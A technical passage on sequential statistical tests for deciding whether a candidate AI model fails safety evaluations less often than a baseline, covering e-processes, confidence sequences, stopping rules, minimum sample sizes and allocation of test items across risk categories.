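The evaluator fixes ρ in advance, and its value determines the number of items at which the interval is tightest relative to the alternatives. An interval that is tight around 100 items is wider than necessary around 100,000. At its best point, the 95% interval extends 3.03 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues found that a more flexible mixture can keep the interval less than twice as wide as an ordinary one across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

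The normal mixture is weak here because it allows for the largest possible standard deviation, which is 1 for values between −1 and 1. The models usually do equally well, so the true standard deviation in the example is 0.28. With an average difference of 0.046, the interval would exclude zero after about 4,350 items. If the differences were normally distributed with the true variance, about 330 would be enough.

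Empirical-Bernstein intervals reduce this waste by using the variation in the data. In the version by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, X = (D + 1)/2, the centre is an average of the X values weighted by λ, and the half-width is

[log(2/α) + Σ (X_i − μ̂_{i−1})² (−log(1 − λ_i) − λ_i)] / Σ λ_i.

Here μ̂_{i−1} is the estimate of the mean just before item i. Results close to this estimate add little to the width. Doubling both ends of the interval and subtracting 1 converts them back to the scale of Δ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report that their formula is more than 500 times faster to compute than an earlier empirical-Bernstein mixture of similar width. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) derives another variant by averaging over λ. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the sets that come directly from the betting game are even tighter, especially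 when the data are skewed and low in variance, as differences between two mostly safe models often are. The evaluator has to find the ends of these sets numerically, but this takes little computation compared with running the models.

A test stops early when the candidate has scored unusually well so far, so the average at the stopping point tends to exaggerate the improvement. The confidence sequence still covers the true gap with the stated probability, so reporting its interval helps readers avoid reading too much into that average.

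### Likelihood ratios chosen in hindsight

An evaluator might want to avoid choosing λ by always using the value that would have worked best on the results so far. With a disagreements that favour the candidate and b that favour the baseline, the evidence would be

(2a/(a + b))^a × (2b/(a + b))^b.

When a is larger than b, this is the generalized likelihood ratio: the highest probability of the results under any failure rates, divided by their highest probability under rates for which the candidate is no safer. For 13 against 3 it is about 29, almost the same as in the worked run. But choosing λ in hindsight makes the game unfair, so 20 is no longer a safe threshold.

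Garivier and Kaufmann proved a threshold for a similar rule that treats the models' responses as separate observations instead of pairs. When comparing two models, the evaluator stops once the logarithm of the ratio exceeds log(2t/α), where t is the number of responses so far. At 414 responses, 207 from each model, the threshold is 9.7, compared with log 20 = 3.0 for the betting test. Their proof replaces the maximum in hindsight with an average over all possible failure rates. This average is a proper probability distribution, and the maximum is at most 2t times as large as the average.

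Russac, Katsimerou and colleagues (2021), in *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations*, studied almost the same problem as a safety comparison by category. They compare new versions of a web page with a control, on groups of visitors that count with known weights. The threshold that they take from the theory is

6J log log t + log(1/α) + K,

plus a term that they specify only up to a constant, where J is the number of groups and K the number of new versions. For one new version, four groups and 414 observations it exceeds 47 even without that term. In their experiments, Russac and colleagues use log((1 + log t)/α) instead, which is about 4.9 in this case. They call it "heavily stylized" and acknowledge that it "omits several union bounds", steps that add up the chances of different errors. Since the length of a test is roughly proportional to the threshold, the proven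 version would take more than nine times as long.

In a simulation of 1,000 problems with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the looser threshold's error rate was far below the stated risk. This is good evidence that the proven threshold is too cautious for typical cases. However, rates drawn this way usually differ widely, while false approvals are most likely when a candidate is about as safe as the baseline. An evaluator who promises a regulator an error level of 5% should use a proven threshold or the betting test, and could use the looser threshold for internal experiments.

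Likelihood-ratio rules are still important because they work with any sampling rule, including Track-and-Stop's. They can also include a margin, and *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) gives an explicit threshold for that case when the data's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (2018), by Kaufmann and Koolen, contains a lower threshold that still limits wrong verdicts, but the corresponding confidence region can miss the true values too often.

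### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical trials often use group-sequential tests, in which researchers look at the results only a few times. Pocock's method, from 1977, uses the same critical value at every look, set so that the total chance of a false positive is α. For five equally spaced looks and a two-sided error level of 5%, the average difference must be at least 2.41 standard errors from zero, instead of the 1.96 required for a single look. This threshold is lower than the normal mixture's 3.03 because Pocock's method only has to cover the planned looks.

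*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's approach to comparisons between AI models, with batches of 100 items. The paper lists three assumptions: the observations are independent, the test statistic is approximately normal, and the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance. The normal approximation can be poor in safety tests, where failures are rare. In the example, 100 items contain only about eight disagreements.

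The plan also sets a maximum number of items. An evaluator who narrowly misses the critical value at the last look cannot add 200 items and test again without raising the error level. With an e-process, the evaluator can resume an unfinished test, or multiply its e-value by the e-value from a later run on new items. *Generic E-variables for exact sequential k-sample tests that allow for optional stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2024) emphasizes this difference. Group-sequential tests are therefore attractive when each batch is large and the schedule is firm, while e-processes are more suitable when the budget may change or several teams may contribute results.

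### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Pilditch's software package, optstop, instead aims for a precise estimate of a model's score. It stops testing the model on a task when the Bayesian credible interval for the score is narrower than a set width, such as 0.05. This interval contains the true score with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and a prior distribution, which is the set of assumptions about plausible scores before the test. The package can also stop if the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the set width. When the measured success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, because a few rare successes may matter most.

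An evaluator could apply the same rule to Δ. The test would then end with an estimate precise to within about 2.5 percentage points, whether or not the interval excludes zero. This helps describe how much two models differ, but a release decision may depend on the sign of a smaller gap.

Pilditch justifies a Bayesian approach with the stopping rule principle. A Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior and on how probable the observed results are under each possible gap between the models, and the reason for stopping changes neither. Suppose two evaluators have the same results, 12 of 16 disagreements in the candidate's favour, but one had planned to stop at that point and the other had been checking after every item. The sign test's p-value of 0.038 is valid only for the first evaluator. A Bayesian finds it strange that the evaluators' intentions should change what can be concluded about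 the models from the same results.

The frequentist objection is about how often the whole procedure leads to a false approval. With a flat prior and roughly normal data, the probability that the candidate is safer exceeds 97.5% exactly when the ordinary 95% interval lies above zero. An evaluator who stops then is using the rule that gave 16.38% false positives in Hait's simulation. A normal prior centred on zero makes early errors less likely, but if the two models were equally safe and the number of items had no limit, the probability would still exceed 97.5% eventually.

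Bayesians can reply that their probabilities are correct on average over the gaps that the prior describes. If gaps between new and old models followed the prior, the candidate would be safer in at least 97.5% of the cases where the evaluator stopped at that level. The dispute is about whether to judge a procedure by its average performance over the prior or by its performance for each possible gap, including zero. A developer can reasonably use its own prior to decide where to spend its testing budget, but a regulator has no reason to share that prior, particularly when the developer gains from an approval. The frequentist guarantee is therefore the better basis for a release decision.

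The two approaches partly overlap. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, averaging over a prior for any values a hypothesis leaves open. Turner and colleagues explain that if the null hypothesis is fully specified, their evidence measure is a Bayes factor, and a threshold of 1/α controls false positives. But the null hypothesis that two failure rates are equal leaves their common value open. They checked a standard family of Bayes factors for this problem, and none of the applicable versions had the guarantee against false positives. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, also concludes that Bayes factors are immune to the stopping rule only under specific conditions. Using a prior only to choose how to bet does not affect the guarantee, which holds for any λ chosen in advance.

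Pilditch acknowledges that optstop guarantees the width of an interval but not how often it contains the true value. In a simulation with moderate differences between items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so an evaluator should not assume that such an interval has a 6% error rate. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to the limited amount of data.

### Stopping for harm or futility

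An evaluator also needs to know when a candidate is clearly worse than the baseline. A second e-process, with the factor 1 − λD, measures the evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate is at least as safe. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a method for testing how AI models read financial charts, uses two mirrored processes like these. If both have a threshold of 1/α, the total chance of a false verdict in either direction is at most 2α. To limit that total to 5%, an evaluator can set both thresholds to 40.

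The thresholds can differ. Rejecting an equally safe candidate is usually less serious than approving a dangerous one, so an evaluator might stop for harm at 10 and approve only at 20. Stopping for harm cannot increase the number of false approvals, since it only ends tests that might otherwise have led to one. For the same reason, the evaluator can abandon a test after one alarming response without weakening the guarantee on approvals.

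Turner and colleagues illustrate the value of such a rule with SWEPIS, a clinical trial stopped early because of harm. Stopping early departed from the sampling plan, which invalidated the p-value and made it hard to say whether there had been enough evidence to stop. Turner and colleagues reanalysed the data with an e-process and found sufficient evidence after the same number of events.

Stopping for futility means ending the test when a positive verdict has become unlikely. Suppose the maximum is 400 items and the evidence is only 0.05 after 300. To reach 20, it would have to grow by a factor of 400, which takes 13 favourable disagreements in a row at λ = 0.59. The remaining 100 items will probably contain only about eight disagreements of either kind. Stopping for futility does not increase the chance of a false approval, but it can end the test of a candidate that would have recovered.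 The evaluator can limit this risk by stopping only when the evidence falls below 0.1. For a candidate with exactly the example's rates, Ville's inequality, applied to the inverse of the evidence, shows that the probability of the evidence ever falling that low is at most 10%.

### Why "no verdict" does not mean "equally safe"

Stopping for futility or reaching the maximum number of items does not show that the models are equally safe. Suppose the budget ends after 207 pairs, with 12 of 16 disagreements in the candidate's favour. The evidence for an improvement is about 7, which is too low for a verdict. With λ set in advance at 0.6 for the lower end and 0.5 for the upper, gaps from about −0.008 to +0.091 remain possible at an error level of 5% for each end, so the candidate could be slightly worse than the baseline or could fail on about nine fewer items per hundred.

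The same results do show that the candidate is at most 0.02 worse than the baseline, since the evidence for this claim is above 80. An evaluator running a confidence sequence can report this weaker claim without a separate test, because the sequence covers every possible gap at once.

Very low evidence does not prove that the candidate is as safe as the baseline or that it is less safe. For two equally safe models that disagree on 7.8% of items, the evidence with λ = 0.59 typically falls to about 0.03 after 207 pairs. It would also fall if the candidate were less safe, or if the candidate were safer but λ were too high. To conclude that two models are equally safe within a margin m, an evaluator has to show that Δ is above −m and below m. With a margin of 0.02, the interval from −0.008 to +0.091 meets only the first condition.

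## How many items a verdict takes

In the example with four categories, the betting test needed roughly 207 pairs of responses to show that the candidate is safer. No valid test that ignores the categories can need fewer on average, because the failure rates set the minimum. An evaluator can calculate this minimum for any assumed rates before running any items, and use it to check whether a suite is large enough, whether to give both models the same items, and how many more items a tighter margin would require.

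### The nearest rates that would reverse the verdict

A valid test has to approve the candidate at its true failure rates and almost never approve it at rates that would make it no safer than the baseline. Of the rates that would make it no safer, those closest to the true rates are the hardest to rule out. In the example, only the baseline fails on 6.2% of items drawn by weight, and only the candidate fails on 1.6%. The closest rates with no improvement are 3.9% for each.

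The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how fast data separate two such possibilities. If an outcome x has probability P(x) at the true rates and R(x) at the alternative ones, the divergence is

KL(P, R) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/R(x)).

This is the average amount that one item adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio when P is true. In the example it is

0.062 log(0.062/0.039) + 0.016 log(0.016/0.039) = 0.0145.

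Items on which the models do equally well add nothing, because they are equally common under both possibilities.

The lower limit follows in three steps. First, a test that uses N items on average collects N × KL(P, R) on average. Second, the verdict is a summary of the results, and a summary cannot separate P from R better than the results do. Third, suppose the test approves the candidate with probability at least 1 − α under P and at most α under R. The divergence between these two approval probabilities is then at least kl(α, 1 − α), where kl(x, y) stands for the divergence of a yes-or-no outcome that has probability x in one case and y in the other. Here it works out as

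kl(α, 1 − α) = (1 − 2α) log((1 − α)/α).

Therefore

N × KL(P, R) ≥ kl(α, 1 − α).

This holds for every R that reverses the verdict, and the nearest one gives the strictest limit.

At α = 0.05, kl(α, 1 − α) is 2.65, so the example needs at least 183 pairs if the test may miss a safer candidate 5% of the time. If the test must eventually approve every safer candidate, log(1/α), or 3.00, replaces 2.65, and the minimum rises to 207 pairs. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) proved the log(1/α) bound in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* for every α and almost any pair of hypotheses, as long as the observations are independent draws from one distribution. With the best λ, the logarithm of the betting test's evidence grows by exactly the divergence, 0.0145 per pair, so no other measure of evidence would shorten the test. The calculations below use 3.00.

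### The characteristic time

An evaluator who can choose the model and the category for each call can make the test shorter. Let p_aj be the failure rate of model a in category j, and w_aj the share of calls that go to that model and category. The characteristic time T* is defined by

1/T* = max over w of [ min over r of Σ w_aj kl(p_aj, r_aj) ],

where the sum runs over both models and all categories, and r stands for any failure rates that would reverse the verdict. For given shares, the minimum finds the reversing rates that are hardest to rule out. The maximum then picks the shares that rule out even these as fast as possible. The expected number of calls is at least T* × kl(α, 1 − α).

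Garivier and Kaufmann derived this formula for finding the best of several options. Russac and colleagues extended it to comparing new versions with a control across several groups. Here the control is the baseline, the new version is the candidate, and the groups are the J risk categories.

The formula becomes much simpler if the results are roughly normal, since the divergence is then (p − r)²/(2σ²), half the squared distance between the rates, measured in standard deviations. For the example, with separate items for each model and the best shares, the nearest reversing rates are:

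| Category | Baseline, true and reversing | Candidate, true and reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10% → 7.7% | 6% → 7.8% |
| Cyber misuse | 20% → 17.0% | 12% → 14.5% |
| Weapons | 5% → 3.4% | 5% → 6.6% |
| Harassment | 30% → 26.5% | 24% → 27.2% |

At these rates, both models fail on 11.5% of items overall, so there is no improvement, though no rate has moved by more than 3.5 percentage points. The weapons category also contributes, although its true gap is zero, because the evaluator cannot assume in advance that the models are equal there. Each call adds 0.00286 on average to the evidence against these rates, so reaching 3.00 takes about 1,050 calls.

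### Four degrees of control over the categories

Russac and colleagues distinguish four modes. In the active mode, the evaluator chooses the category of each item, as with a labelled library of prompts. In the proportional mode, items arrive in a fixed mix of categories, for example from user traffic, and the evaluator sees the category before deciding which model to run. In the agnostic mode, the evaluator picks the model first and learns the category afterwards. In the oblivious mode, nobody labels the items.

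The table gives T* for two models under the normal approximation. The standard deviations of a single pass-or-fail result in category j are b_j for the baseline and c_j for the candidate, so b_j is 0.3 for a failure rate of 10%. The share of category j among arriving items is f_j. The last column applies the formulas to the example with α = 0.05 and items arriving in proportion to the weights.

| Mode | T* | Calls |
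|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 (Σ q_j (b_j + c_j))² / Δ² | 1,047 |
| Proportional | 2 Σ (q_j²/f_j)(b_j + c_j)² / Δ² | 1,103 |
| Agnostic | 2 (√(Σ q_j² b_j²/f_j) + √(Σ q_j² c_j²/f_j))² / Δ² | 1,105 |
| Oblivious | 2 (b + c)² / Δ², with b and c from the overall failure rates | 1,156 |

More control can never increase the minimum, because the evaluator can ignore it. But in the example, choosing the categories saves only about 5% compared with sampling them by weight. Russac and colleagues found similarly small differences when they simulated 3,000 problems with two new versions and between two and ten groups. Their strategy needed an average of 14,871 observations in the active mode, 15,231 in the proportional mode and 15,444 in the agnostic mode. Dividing the observations evenly regardless of the results took 21,586.

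Choosing each item's category saves many more calls when items arrive in the wrong mix. The regulator's weights put 0.7 on weapons and give a gap of 0.018. If only 20% of arriving items concern weapons, an evaluator who has to take items as they come needs at least 10,500 calls, while one who can ask for more weapons items needs about 5,000.

Russac and colleagues also proved that these minimums can be reached in the limit. Their version of Track-and-Stop estimates the failure rates during the test and adjusts the split of calls toward the one that would be best if the estimates were correct. When the evaluator sees the categories, its expected number of calls divided by log(1/α) approaches T* as α becomes small. Unlabelled items are harder to handle in general, because a mixture of several distributions has a more complicated shape than its parts. Pass-or-fail results avoid this problem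 because a mixture of them is still pass or fail, so the ordinary method for two options works.

### Running both models on the same items

So far each item has gone to only one model. If both models answer every item, the evaluator works with the paired differences, and Hait gives the corresponding formula:

T* = 2 (Σ q_j σ_j)² / Δ².

In the example, Σ q_j σ_j is 0.263, so T* is 65.4 and the minimum is about 196 pairs. Each pair takes two calls, which makes 392 calls instead of 1,050. Pairing therefore saves more than 600 calls. Choosing the categories optimally saves about 55 calls when the models get separate items, and about 35 when they share them, since paired items drawn by weight would need about 213 pairs. (The exact calculation gave 207, so the normal approximation is off by about 3% here.)

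Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same items. If ρ is the correlation between their failures in a category, the variance of the paired difference is

σ_j² = b_j² + c_j² − 2ρ b_j c_j.

In the example, the correlation ρ ranges from 0.58 for cyber misuse to 0.79 for weapons, so pairing cancels much of the variation. When both models have the same standard deviation, the paired test needs 1 − ρ times as many calls as the test with separate items, so a correlation of 0.6 saves 60% of the calls. Choosing categories helps only to the extent that their variability differs. In the example, b_j + c_j is about twice as large for harassment as for weapons, but exploiting even that difference saves only 5%.

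If the models' failures were uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and the failure rates stayed the same, the example would take about 1,057 calls with shared items, slightly more than with separate ones. This could happen with models from two developers whose safety training has little in common. Pairing would make the test longer if the correlation were negative, which can happen when developers build the suite around the baseline's known failures and add prompts that only the candidate handles badly. The evaluator can estimate the correlation with a small pilot run on shared items before choosing a design.

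Pairing also forces the evaluator to run both models equally often. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, showed that with separate observations the best split is in proportion to the standard deviations, and that an equal split needs up to twice as many. Combining this with the formula for σ_j² shows that pairing saves calls in a category only if

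ρ > (b_j − c_j)² / (4 b_j c_j).

For cyber misuse the right side is about 0.01, so almost any positive correlation makes pairing worthwhile. If the baseline failed on 30% of items and the candidate on 0.3%, the right side would exceed 1 and no correlation would be enough, but a gap that large takes only about 20 calls to establish anyway. Pairing is therefore a good default for successive versions of a model, because shared training makes overlapping failures likely and the gaps are small. It is even better if the evaluator already has the baseline's graded responses to the same items, because each pair then needs only one new call.

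### Comparison with a test of fixed size

A conventional test of the example, with paired items in proportion to the weights and a one-sided error level of 5%, would need about 219 pairs for 80% power and 304 for 90%. A sequential test would need at least 213 pairs on average, so a test limited to 213 pairs would often end before reaching a verdict. These figures are not directly comparable, because a conventional test with 80% power misses one safer candidate in five, whereas the sequential test continues until it approves.

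The theoretical advantage of sequential tests is also smaller than their reputation suggests. Suppose an evaluator knows both failure rates, but not which model has which. The only alternative to the truth is then that the rates are swapped, which changes the gap from Δ to −Δ. This is twice as far from the truth as a gap of zero, and information grows with the square of the distance. Here, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, Wald's sequential test needs on average only a quarter as many observations as the best fixed-size test, if the results are normal and both kinds of error are rare. When the rates are unknown, the closest alternative is a gap of zero and the advantage disappears. For pass-or-fail results, the fixed-size test is then even slightly more efficient.

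However, a fixed-size test achieves this only if the developer knows the gap when choosing the size. Suppose a developer plans 304 pairs for a gap of 0.046, but the true gap is half as large. The fixed-size test then has only a 43% chance of detecting the improvement. A sequential test would keep going, using at least 850 pairs on average. If the gap were instead a third larger than expected, a sequential test could need as few as about 120 pairs on average, while the fixed-size test would still use all 304. The strongest reason to test sequentially is therefore that nobody knows the gap beforehand.

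### Why working tests need more than the minimum

The lower limit holds at every error level α, but the proof that a strategy can reach it applies only as α approaches zero. At α = 0.05, a test that has to estimate the failure rates as it runs needs noticeably more items than the limit.

One way to estimate how many calls a test needs in practice is to replace log(1/α) with the threshold the test uses. For unlabelled items and separate calls, the minimum in the example is about 1,160 calls. With the looser threshold that Russac and colleagues use in their experiments, the estimate is about 2,000. In one of their simulated problems, the average length of the adaptive tests was very close to an estimate of this kind. With Garivier and Kaufmann's proven threshold, the estimate is about 4,700, four times the minimum.

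Betting-style tests on paired items come closer to the theoretical minimum. Hait replayed two language models' recorded answers to a general-knowledge benchmark under three weightings of its subjects. The theoretical minimum was between 105 and 117 pairs, and an empirical-Bernstein test stopped at medians of 185 to 205, about 1.7 times as many. At the same ratio, the example would take about 330 pairs, more than the 304 of a fixed-size test with 90% power, so an evaluator who knew the gap in advance would do better to use the fixed-size test. Planning for two or three times the theoretical minimum number of pairs in a sequential test is reasonable, since individual tests also vary around their average.

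### Small gaps and exact ties

The number of items needed grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. If the paired differences vary as much as in the example, a gap of 0.02 takes at least 1,040 pairs, a gap of 0.01 takes 4,100 and a gap of 0.005 takes almost 17,000.

For very small gaps, the expected number of items grows slightly faster than 1/Δ². A test that must work for every positive gap cannot be tuned to a particular one. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, for a fixed α, the expected number of items such a test needs grows like (1/Δ²) log log(1/Δ), except for a sparse set of gaps. The extra factor matters little in practice. As the gap shrinks from 0.046 to 0.001, log log(1/Δ) rises only from 1.1 to 1.9, while 1/Δ² becomes more than 2,000 times larger.

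When the two models are exactly tied, the nearest rates that would reverse the verdict are the true rates themselves, so the divergence is zero and T* is infinite. Russac and colleagues therefore exclude ties from their theory, but an evaluator cannot, because a developer may change a model's coding ability and barely affect its safety, and a near-tie is then the most likely outcome.

With a margin m, a tie requires a finite number of pairs, because Δ + m replaces Δ in the formula. When there is no true gap and m = 0.02, the minimum is about 1,040 pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues note that bandit researchers similarly add a tolerance ε and accept any option whose average is within ε of the best.

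Shrinking the margin increases the number of pairs needed as steeply as shrinking the gap does. With m = 0.01, two equally safe models need 4,100 pairs. The margin also moves the impossible case to a candidate that is worse than the baseline by exactly m, and a candidate only slightly inside that limit still needs many pairs. With m = 0.02, a candidate that fails one percentage point more often than the baseline meets the claim, but proving it takes as many pairs as proving a tie with m = 0.01. Developers who want quick approvals therefore need candidates that are clearly inside the margin. A wider margin would also shorten testing, but the evaluator would have to accept more failures.

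### Rare failures

Severe harms are often rare in tests, and when failures are rare, even a large relative improvement is hard to detect. The table shows the minimum number of calls needed to detect that a candidate's failure rate is half the baseline's, in a single category with separate items and α = 0.05.

| Baseline's rate | Candidate's rate | Calls | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 640 | about 50 |
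| 1% | 0.5% | 6,900 | about 55 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 70,000 | about 55 |

The evidence comes almost entirely from failures. When the baseline's failure rate is lower, the evaluator needs about the same number of failures but has to collect more harmless responses to find them. For low rates, the minimum average number of calls needed to detect a halving is about 70 divided by the baseline's rate. A category with 1,000 items allows 2,000 calls across the two models, which is enough on average to detect a halving from about 3.5%, but not from 1%.

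Pairing can reduce the number of items needed, but only by a limited amount. In the best case, the candidate fails only on items that the baseline also fails. If the baseline fails on 0.1% of items and the candidate on 0.05%, the models then disagree on one item in 2,000, always in the candidate's favour. A betting test can at most double its evidence at each disagreement, so it needs five disagreements for the evidence to pass 20. That takes 10,000 pairs on average, or 20,000 calls.

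Rare failures take many calls to test, even with a margin. A margin of 0.02 would allow a failure rate of 0.1% to rise more than twentyfold. Showing that the rate has not risen by half requires a margin of 0.0005. With separate items, that test would take about 96,000 calls if the two models were equally safe.

Evaluators can reduce the number of calls needed by using prompts designed to provoke failures, which raises both models' failure rates. If the rates rise from 0.1% and 0.05% to 10% and 5%, the minimum falls from 70,000 calls to 640. The verdict then applies only to those prompts, and evaluators need a separate argument that a model which resists them better is also safer in ordinary use.

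## Dividing the items among risk categories

Sampling each category in proportion to its weight is simple, but it rarely gives the shortest test for an overall verdict. The shortest test takes more items from categories where the paired difference varies a lot, and corrects for the uneven sampling when combining the results. The saving is small in the example with four categories, but it can be much larger when items differ in cost, or when the paired difference varies least in the most heavily weighted category. An evaluator who estimates the best division from too few results can end up with a longer test than proportional sampling would give.

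### The Neyman rule

Suppose an evaluator runs n_j pairs in category j, averages the paired differences in each category and combines the averages using the weights. The variance of the combined estimate is

q_1²σ_1²/n_1 + … + q_J²σ_J²/n_J.

One more pair in category j lowers this by q_j²σ_j²/(n_j(n_j + 1)). If the evaluator has divided 100 pairs by weight into 40, 30, 20 and 10, another harassment pair lowers the variance about 6.5 times as much as another weapons pair. Moving pairs between categories stops helping once q_jσ_j/n_j is about the same in all of them, which gives the shares

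w_j = q_jσ_j / (q_1σ_1 + … + q_Jσ_J).

The statistician Jerzy Neyman described this rule in 1934 for surveys with a fixed budget. It also minimizes the length of a sequential test with paired items, because the shares affect the characteristic time only through the same variance. The table compares it with two simpler rules at α = 0.05.

| Rule | Self-harm | Cyber misuse | Weapons | Harassment | Minimum pairs |
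|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 246 |
| By weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 213 |
| Neyman | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 196 |

Cyber misuse receives the most items, although self-harm has a larger weight. Weapons receives about half as many items as it would if items were divided in proportion to weight, because the two models rarely differ on weapons items.

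Relative to sampling by weight, the Neyman rule multiplies the minimum number of pairs by

(Σ q_jσ_j)² / Σ q_jσ_j²,

which is never above 1. It is 0.92 in the example, a saving of 8%. The result depends on which categories carry the weight. With the regulator's weights, which put 0.7 on the stable weapons category, the ratio is 0.84, and the minimum falls from about 830 pairs to 695.

If each item goes to only one model, the evaluator also has to choose which model receives it. Russac and colleagues show that each combination of model and category should then receive a share of the items proportional to the category's weight times the standard deviation of that model's results in that category.

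### When some items cost more

If a pair in category j costs c_j, the best shares are proportional to q_jσ_j/√c_j. Quadrupling a category's cost per pair therefore halves its number of pairs relative to the other categories.

Suppose a weapons pair costs 16 units and any other pair costs one, because specialists have to grade the weapons responses. The minimum total cost is then about 850 units when sampling by weight, 512 with the Neyman shares and 343 with the cost-adjusted shares. Costs therefore matter far more than the differences in variance in this example. The cheapest design takes 238 pairs, more than the Neyman rule, but only seven of them concern weapons. Those seven may be enough for assessing the overall gap, since the models so rarely differ on weapons, but they provide too little data to conclude much about weapons specifically.

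### Small errors are cheap, starving a category is not

An evaluator does not need the exact shares. If the best shares are w_j* and the evaluator uses w_j instead, the minimum number of pairs grows by the fraction

Σ (w_j − w_j*)²/w_j.

Doubling the share of weapons items in the example, and reducing the other shares in proportion, makes the test 7% longer. Cutting that share from 11% to 1% makes the test 96% longer. Because the share is in the denominator, the average for a category with very few items is so uncertain that it dominates the error of the whole estimate. Methods for learning the shares therefore need to guard mainly against sampling a category too rarely.

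### Learning the shares during the run

The Neyman rule requires the standard deviations σ_j, which nobody knows before the test. Estimating them from a small pilot in every category and treating the estimates as true is risky when failures are rare. The models in the example differ on 2% of weapons items, so a pilot of 20 weapons pairs has a 67% chance of containing no difference. In that case the estimated σ_j is zero, the rule assigns no more items to weapons, and the evaluator never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

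Choosing which group to sample from estimated variances can give a less accurate overall error rate than dividing the items equally. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, simulated a model with error rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35% in five groups and estimated its overall error rate from 100 to 2,000 items. A rule that always sampled the group with the largest estimated reduction in variance had 4.7 to 79 times the squared error of an evaluator who knew the variances. Dividing the items equally gave only 1.36 to 1.49 times that evaluator's squared error.

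They found the same pattern in a classifier's mistakes on real online comments, which they grouped by the classifier's confidence. With 2,000 labels, the ideal division assigned 703 to the least confident group, while the greedy rule assigned 1,506 and had 34 times the squared error. With 100 labels, the greedy rule had only 1.8 times the squared error. The ratio grew because the ideal division kept improving with more labels, while the greedy rule gave some groups too few.

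Morikawa and colleagues' own method, posterior sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each group's variance. Before each item, it draws one variance per group from these distributions and samples the group where the drawn value implies the largest improvement. A group with few items so far has a wide distribution, so its drawn variance is occasionally large and it receives another item. The method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the simulation and 8% on the comments.

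Track-and-Stop, the strategy of Garivier and Kaufmann, solves the problem more directly. They call relying on early estimates "always hazardous" and require a minimum amount of sampling everywhere. Applied to paired items in J categories, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the rates of each kind of disagreement, and from them σ_j, using all results so far.
2. Calculate the best shares as if these estimates were correct. With roughly normal results, this is the Neyman formula.
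3. If any category has had no more than √t items, where t is the total so far, take the next item from that category.
4. Otherwise, take it from the category that is furthest behind its calculated share.
5. Update the evidence, and stop if it has reached the threshold.

If the first 100 pairs were divided into 40, 30, 20 and 10, the best shares in the example would have given about 37, 38, 11 and 14. Cyber misuse, the second category, has the largest shortfall, at eight pairs, so the next item comes from that category.

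The minimum in step 3 grows more slowly than the total number of items, so its share shrinks as the test continues. After 200 pairs, each category is guaranteed about 14 pairs, or 7%. Even if the evaluator saw no disagreement on weapons and sampled it only at this minimum, the test would need about 2% more pairs than with perfect shares.

However, the minimum forces nearly equal sampling until t reaches about J², which leaves little room for adaptation when there are many categories. Four categories require about 16 pairs to reach that point, but 16 categories require about 256, more than the whole test in the example uses. An evaluator with many categories would do better to start from the weights and adjust them only when there is enough evidence.

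### Why the choice must come before the result

The evaluator may use all earlier results to choose the next item's category, but not the result of that item. Suppose two equally safe models differ on 8% of items, with each model doing better on half of those. An evaluator runs one self-harm item and one cyber misuse item, looks at both results and records only the one that is better for the candidate. The recorded difference is +1 7.8% of the time and −1 0.2% of the time, so the candidate appears to have an average advantage of almost 0.08. No stopping rule can correct this, because the recorded differences have a positive expected value.

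The same error can occur without any intention to cheat. An evaluator who runs many items in parallel might count whichever finish first. A refusal usually takes less time to generate than a long harmful answer, so the first results would contain too few failures. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, deal with this by numbering requests in advance and fixing which ones will count, so a fast response cannot replace a slow one. They can still start extra requests early to keep their computers busy, then discard those not needed for the final division.

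As long as the evaluator chooses the sampling rule in advance, a bad rule makes the test longer but does not change the error level. A team can therefore try different ways of dividing the items without proving the error guarantee again each time.

### Importance weighting and its penalty

Multiplying each paired difference by q_j/w_j, known as importance weighting, works only if the evaluator draws the category at random with known probabilities. Track-and-Stop usually chooses the category deterministically, which suits stopping rules based on likelihood ratios but gives no probability to divide by. Hait draws the category from a mixture of the estimated best shares and a fixed set of exploration shares. The weight on the exploration shares shrinks over time, but slowly enough that every category keeps receiving items.

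The weighted difference has variance

Σ q_j²(σ_j² + d_j²)/w_j − Δ².

The gaps d_j appear because drawing the category at random adds variation when the gaps differ between categories. This variance is smallest when the shares are proportional to q_j√(σ_j² + d_j²), which Hait calls the second-moment proposal.

A centred score removes the extra variation. Before each item, the evaluator estimates every category gap from earlier results and calls the estimates g_j. When the next item comes from category j, the score is

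(q_1g_1 + … + q_Jg_J) + (q_j/w_j)(D − g_j).

The centred estimator's average is exactly Δ even if the gap estimates are poor, because their errors cancel between its two parts. As the estimates improve, the variance approaches Σ q_j²σ_j²/w_j, and the Neyman shares are again the best. In the example, centring saves only about two pairs out of 215, because all the gaps are small compared with the standard deviations. It saves more when a candidate has fixed a common failure in one category and left the others unchanged.

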